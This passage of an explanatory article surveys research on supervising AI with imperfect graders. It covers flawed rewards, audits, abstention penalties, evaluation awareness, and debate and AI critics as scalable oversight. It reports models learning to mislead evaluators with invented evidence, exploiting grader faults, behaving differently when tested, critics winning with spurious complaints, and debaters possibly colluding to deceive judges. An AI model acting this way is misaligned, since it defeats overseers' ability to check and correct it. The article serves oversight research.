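After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. Evaluators rejected fewer of the trained model's wrong answers to the questions than they would have by guessing at random. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model defended its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

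Wen and colleagues also trained a model with actual correctness as the reward. Its answers became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the main cause. The models were small and are now several generations old, and people had only three minutes to check a long passage, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models or to a lawyer who has several hours.

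In the threshold model, a drop in detection on this scale could make fabrication worthwhile. A reviewer who checks half of all claims and notices 59% of the false ones among them catches 29.5% of all false claims, which is enough to deter fabrication at a penalty of 4. If detection falls to 34.9%, the reviewer catches only 17.5%, which is too few to deter it. A reviewer who measured the detection rate before training would not expect this change.

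### Random and systematic grading errors

Some experiments with faulty graders found almost no harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an AI model on short programming problems and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With correct grading, the model's average score was 0.890. With 20% of groups reversed, the score was less than one percentage point lower, although results varied between runs and the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points. The score was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

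A model can learn from such a bad grader because random errors partly cancel out. Reversing a group's results reverses the adjustment that training would have made. If this happens with probability *p*,

average adjustment = (1 − 2*p*) × correct adjustment.

At *p* = 20%, the average adjustment still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength.

*Rate or Fate* (2026) analyses random grading errors more generally. In its analysis, learning depends on the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the difference is positive, random errors need not prevent the model from learning the task. The reviewer in the earlier example accepts every true claim and catches 15% of false ones, so the difference is 100% − 85% = 15 percentage points. A model trained with this reviewer can therefore learn to prefer true claims to false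 ones, but it can still learn to fabricate a claim when it would otherwise say nothing, because fabrication is rewarded more than silence.

Real graders also make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using graders with known faults. Random errors only delayed learning, and so did a grader that rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid the format. Graders that accepted certain wrong answers did more damage:

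- One accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about the 50th training step it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving.
- Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model added the word and continued to do mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a correctly graded model.
- A third accepted any answer containing "python". The model began to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. For the sum above, it gave about −33 instead of 79.637.

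The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start, and one fault did more damage than another with a strictly higher error rate. The initial error rate covers only answers that the model writes before training, and training then shifts the model towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

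Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software tests with AI graders. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a large grader and to 0.704 with a small one. The graders differed in both how often they were wrong and what kinds of errors they made, and each result comes from a single run, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered more.

A citation checker that only looks up whether a case exists will accept every real case, even if the model misrepresents it. A model trained with this checker as its only grader would probably learn to cite real cases, but it would get no extra reward for citing cases that support its claims.

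Accepted errors can also build up if developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own accepted output. In a simplified model of retraining by Avestimehr and colleagues, each round multiplies the odds of an accepted output, relative to one the grader has never accepted, by e<sup>η</sup>, where η is the strength of the reward. At η = 0.1, the odds are about 148 times as high after 50 rounds. Pulling the model back towards its original behaviour in each round, with strength λ, limits the total increase to a factor of e<sup>η/λ</sup>, or about 2.7 if λ is also 0.1, but the pull also limits how much the model can learn from correct output.

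### What a few audits can do

More data from the same grader does not reveal which wrong answers it accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two cases. In one, every answer the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the model learns the same things and the training records look the same. Software that searches the records for accepted errors will therefore report them equally often in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires another source of information about which answers are correct.

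Moya and colleagues then tested how much of this information is necessary. They trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned full marks. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

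In another version, audits revealed whether accepted answers were correct. The researchers used the errors they found to steer training away from such answers without slowing the rise in accepted ones. The model was right 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The audits were always accurate, and copying the hint was the same trick each time, so catching it in some answers helped remove it from the rest. Invented citations may have less in common, so catching some may do less to prevent others.

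*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports weaker results for random audits. Its models were trained on programming problems with weak tests that a program could pass without solving the problem, and an auditor checked some of the passes with stronger tests. When the auditor chose individual passes at random, 46% to 56% of programs still cheated late in training. When it chose whole groups of answers at random, 36% to 52% did. Starting with the groups in which the fewest programs had passed reduced cheating to almost zero within about ten training steps and took about half as many audits. This follows the rule that reviewers should first check the items most likely to be wrong, since a pass is more suspicious when most attempts at a problem fail.

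The targeted audits worked only when a caught cheat scored less than an honest failure. With 1 point for a pass and 0 for an honest failure, targeted audits were no better than random ones if a caught cheat also scored 0. Lowering that score to −1 made them effective. In the threshold formula, a penalty of 0 means that cheating has a higher expected score than failing honestly unless the auditor catches every case, while a penalty of 1 lowers the required catch rate to one-half.

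### Rewarding honest uncertainty

A developer can also encourage a model to admit uncertainty by penalizing wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the grader catches every error, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100.

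With partial checking, the required chance is lower. If the reviewer catches a share *x* = *s* × *d* of wrong answers, and the others earn full marks, answering pays when

chance of being right > 1 − 1 ÷ (*x* × (1 + λ)).

The table uses a penalty of 4.

| Wrong answers caught | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 20% or fewer | 0% |

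If the reviewer catches only 15% of errors, the developer would have to raise the penalty from 4 to about 32 to restore the 80% requirement. With that penalty and a quarter of the answers checked, even an answer certain to be correct would no longer be worth giving if the reviewer wrongly flagged more than 12% of the correct answers it examined. GPT-4o exceeded that rate in Verma's test.

Rewards for admitting uncertainty have reduced errors in several experiments. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full marks for correct answers and for answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise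 have got wrong. A model that always abstained would also have earned full marks, so the method relies on starting with a model that already answers questions and changing it as little as possible.

Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens when a correct answer always scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores best and the model does it more often. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that group. *TruthRL* (2025) found that abstentions became less common in groups that included at least one correct answer. Whether a model learns to abstain too often therefore depends partly on whether the training questions are easy enough for it to get some right.

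Another approach is to have the model always answer and state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours this kind of training, which rewards correctness and applies the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81, while the same answer given with 30% confidence receives 0.09. On average, the penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches how often the grader marks such answers correct.

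Partial checking can teach a model to be overconfident, even under a scoring rule meant to encourage honesty. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the grader misses half of its errors. The grader then marks 80% of the answers as correct, so training rewards the model for stating 80% confidence.

### When a sample stops representing the rest

Training can also make a reviewer's estimate of the remaining errors too low. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of one half of these errors and 10% of the other half, or 50% overall. In a large random sample, the reviewer finds errors in 5% of the claims, divides by 50%, and correctly estimates an error rate of 10%.

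Now suppose training eliminates the errors that are easy to notice and leaves the others. The true error rate falls to 5%, but the reviewer finds errors in only 0.5% of claims. The reviewer divides by the old detection rate and estimates an error rate of 1%. The error rate has halved, but the reviewer thinks it has fallen by 90%. A larger sample would not correct this, because the detection rate has changed. The reviewer would have to measure it again on the kinds of errors the trained model still makes.

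A sample represents the unchecked output only if the model would have written the same things whether or not someone was testing it. A random sample from a finished document meets this condition for that document, but testing a model before release may not, because a test can look different from ordinary use and the model may behave differently as a result.

If a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 test claims, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. That interval describes the model's behaviour in tests. If its error rate in ordinary use is 5%, more of the same tests will narrow the interval around 1% without moving it closer to 5%.

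Recent models consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one model did so in 96% of the episodes in a pre-release test. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

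A model that reasons about whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written reasoning about being tested had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models. Schoen and colleagues found that such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model refuse more requests. These experiments mainly concern safety-related behaviour, so they don't show whether models also invent fewer citations during tests.

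It is also hard to tell how often a model recognises a test. Developers usually have another AI model count mentions of being tested in the model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few in its own tests, but treats the count as a minimum because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training on information about evaluations may make models behave more safely when evaluated, even if they never mention being tested. A low count is therefore weak evidence that test results will carry over to ordinary use.

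Developers can check random samples of finished output from both tests and ordinary use to see whether their error rates differ. If 3 of 300 claims from tests are wrong, compared with 15 of 300 from ordinary use, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The tasks have to be similar, because users' questions may be harder than the test questions. Reviewers should also not know which sample a claim comes from, or they may check one sample more carefully than the other.

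## Can debate and AI critics stretch human checking?

Rating answers, auditing samples and measuring detection rates all take people's time, and more so as AI output becomes longer and more specialised. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Most proposals use other AI systems to reduce how much a person has to read. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Developers reward the model that wins.

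### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a model adds up 1,024 invoices and reports a total of $512,000. It has misread one $100 invoice as $200, so the total is $100 too high. A person who checked every invoice at three minutes each would need 51 hours. In a debate, one model (the proposer) defends the total and another (the critic) attacks it:

1. The proposer gives separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to $512,000.
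2. If the overall total is too high, at least one of the two halves must be too high. The critic picks that half.
3. The proposer splits the disputed half in two, and they repeat the process.

After ten rounds, only one invoice is left. The judge has checked ten additions and now opens that invoice. The whole process takes perhaps ten minutes, and doubling the number of invoices would add only one round.

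The same approach can work without numbers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, the proposer traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

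Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge has to read in an idealised debate. The proposer writes out every step of a computation, and the critic names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs, so

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3.

That is 13 bits for about a thousand steps and 23 bits for about a million. Probabilistically checkable proofs can also be checked by reading very little, but they require a special encoding, whereas here the critic finds the right place to look.

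The formula assumes that the critic can find the faulty step and that the judge always judges it correctly. In a legal argument, one step might be whether an opinion supports a sentence, which takes much longer to judge than a single bit. A critic also needs only one error to win, so a debate shows whether to reject an answer but not how many errors it contains. That is enough for training, where developers need one reward per answer, but a lawyer who must correct every bad citation in a brief would need a separate debate about each of the 60 citations.

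### Flaws that neither side can find

In the invoice example, the critic can find the error by adding up the invoices itself. In a harder case, it may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong. Suppose the proposer supports a false conclusion with 100 claims. Exactly one of them is false, but neither model can work out which. A critic that has to pick one claim will pick a true one and lose the debate 99% of the time.

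This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest proposer can create it by breaking an easy question into very hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

Doubly efficient debate, from 2023, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In the newer version, an honest debater can win with limited computing power even against an opponent that has far more. The drawback is the amount of writing, since the proposer of a large program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

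Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the short arguments but changes the critic's task. The critic, now called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The proposer, now called the prover, must name a claim whose probability is too high or too low and say which, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give all 100 claims a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so on average it cannot find one for which 99% is wrong. If the prover can't fault the probabilities, the estimator wins, so a flaw that nobody can find counts against the model that made the argument.

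Some sound arguments also lose under this rule. Suppose all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The prover can show only that each probability is one percentage point too low, but together those small errors decide whether the conclusion holds. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only if it can find a stable argument, one that does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For example, the case that a program is correct is more stable when the program passes many overlapping tests than when the case depends on every step of a long argument.

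The method protects against false arguments even without stability, so it errs towards rejecting answers. These theorems are about idealised players and are hard to get right. In July 2026 the researchers published a corrected version because the original definition of stability had led to an error in the main theorem.

### Critics that point to likely errors

In a simpler method, without the back-and-forth of debate, an AI critic lists possible errors in an answer and a person judges each complaint. The person no longer has to search the whole answer for errors. Nie and colleagues found that AI models, too, judge a specific complaint more reliably than a whole solution.

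In 2024, OpenAI built an early AI critic called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code. It also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that flags more possible bugs finds more real ones but also reports more false ones. OpenAI found that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The same trade-off would affect a lawyer's time. Suppose 6 of the 60 citations in a brief misrepresent the case they cite, reading a case takes 15 minutes, and the lawyer notices 80% of the errors in the citations they check.

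| What the lawyer reads | Time | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases | 15 h | 4.8 | 3 h 8 min |
| 10 cases flagged by a critic, 5 of them misrepresented | 2 h 30 min | 4 | 38 min |
| 20 cases flagged by a critic, 6 of them misrepresented | 5 h | 4.8 | 1 h 3 min |

Checking the first ten flags saves a lot of time. Checking the next ten takes another two and a half hours and catches only 0.8 more errors on average, which is no better than reading cases at random. But if the lawyer stops after the first ten, they are certain to miss the sixth error, however carefully they read.

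In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known solutions. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without an opponent. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

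| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

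In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's complaints as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the complaint without checking it. Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis, because five pairings cannot separate it from other differences between the models. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut the third gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

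Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The critic's opening message gave almost all the benefit, so a judge could read one critique instead of a whole debate. This is consistent with the theory, because these judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the invoice example, many rounds are necessary because the judge can't look at everything.

### Debate with human judges

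Early experiments with people had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Debate did beat consultancy in a later study in which only the debaters could see the text. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks when judges can also see the text. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages.

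Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows some of the results and includes only AI judges that were given no prior beliefs, alongside the people.

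| Judge | Type of help | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is weaker than it looks. Judges who guessed at random after the debate would have been right about half the time, so guessing could account for 8.7 points of the 16.3-point gain. Guessing would not have helped the consultancy group, which started at 51%. The two groups also had only about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain the difference between their final scores.

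Combining several people's answers by majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, although each additional vote takes another person's time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A supervisor could accept those judgments and send the rest to an expert, but a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

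Other studies of human judges have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system that was usually right. It found no overall advantage from the assistance tested.

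None of these results shows that debate saves time. Reading a 600-word debate takes two or three minutes, about as long as Niwa and colleagues' annotators needed to check a claim against web pages. Debate should save the most time on arguments that would take a person hours or days to check. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of people long arguments with planted errors, letting one group use a debate, and comparing the errors each group found and the hours it spent.

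### Using debate to train models

Debate can also supply the reward during training, where a model might otherwise learn to exploit its grader's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not know the correct answers. When it graded solutions without a critic, its approval rose during training while the model's accuracy fell.

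The researchers then had the same model play both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

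The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors clearly. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious complaints.

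### When the supervisor falls further behind

A weaker judge makes training less reliable. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the proposer reply to the critique made up for this.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap more systematically by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to see through an opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

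chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400</sup>).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. Each model had separate ratings for general ability and for each role in each game, because a model 400 points ahead in general ability may be only slightly better at deceiving an overseer. The table shows the estimated success rates when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

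| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate in the table, but a judge who tossed a coin to choose between the two sides would also be right half the time. More encouragingly, better models were better judges but not more successful debaters, at least on questions about common misconceptions. In the backdoor game, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The success rates in the table also fall further when the systems being overseen are stronger.

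Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Each step is more likely to succeed when the steps are shorter, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a task gives overseers a 400-point advantage, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, while four steps succeed 85% of the time each but only 52% together. Without that advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps together only 6%. A chain therefore helps only when the task gives overseers an advantage.

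AI supervisors may also be biased towards AI output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. A supervisor with this bias could approve work that a human manager would send back.

The bias may extend to related models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models rate their own writing and judgments above those of other models, and that a bias towards judgments from the same model family persists. Models may prefer their own work partly because it is better, but that can't explain Epoch's finding, where the human work was better. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability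 did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

### Opposing lawyers and opposing models

Courts also rely on opponents to expose errors. Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look for invented cases, yet several have missed them. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the invented cases were in a section that neither side disputed. Wanting to win helps expose errors only if the opponent looks in the right place. Debate between models has the same weakness. If neither model challenges a false premise, the judge will have no reason to check it.

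*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that the responding debater, who acts as the critic, has no reason to try if its goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, which is a natural goal to set. In the worst case, the proposer's answer stands in every round and the responder loses every round whatever it does, so all strategies score the same. A measure based on regret instead compares the responder's result with the best it could have achieved, so a critic that misses an error it could have found scores worse than one that had nothing to find. Developers can approximate this measure by planting errors and rewarding the critic for the ones it finds.

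They can do this with thousands of documents, which no law firm could afford, and a trained critic can then check every citation, including those that neither side disputes. In the inspection game described earlier, where human opponents paid $600 to inspect a brief, 44% of filers did not check their work. If software reduced the cost to $6 and still caught every fabrication, that share would fall to 0.4%, because inspecting would be worthwhile even when fabrications were very rare.

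A lawyer who invents a complaint risks a sanction and the judge's trust, but the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had almost nothing to lose. If the judge was going to accept a correct solution, the critic would score close to zero anyway, so it had reason to make any false accusation that might mislead the judge. A penalty for rejected complaints would work like the penalty for wrong answers in the previous section. If a successful complaint earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 4, inventing a complaint raises the critic's expected score only when the chance of persuading the judge is above 80%. But the same penalty would keep the critic from reporting a real error that the judge had less than an 80% chance of recognising, and the judge often needs the most help with those errors.

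Two AI debaters may also share more blind spots than two lawyers do. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles. Opposing lawyers usually differ in training and experience, although they become more alike if both rely on the same AI tools. In *Withers*, both sides filed invented cases. A critic that does well on planted errors may still miss errors the proposer makes itself. Engels and colleagues point out that their version of debate assumes the models really oppose each other, and that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

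A critic from a different developer, with access to a different database, should reduce the overlap. Before relying on it, a developer could have experts list all the errors in a random sample of the proposer's answers, then count how many each candidate critic finds. If a critic from the proposer's model family finds 30% of these errors and an outside critic finds 60%, the outside critic is the better choice, even if it loses more debates.
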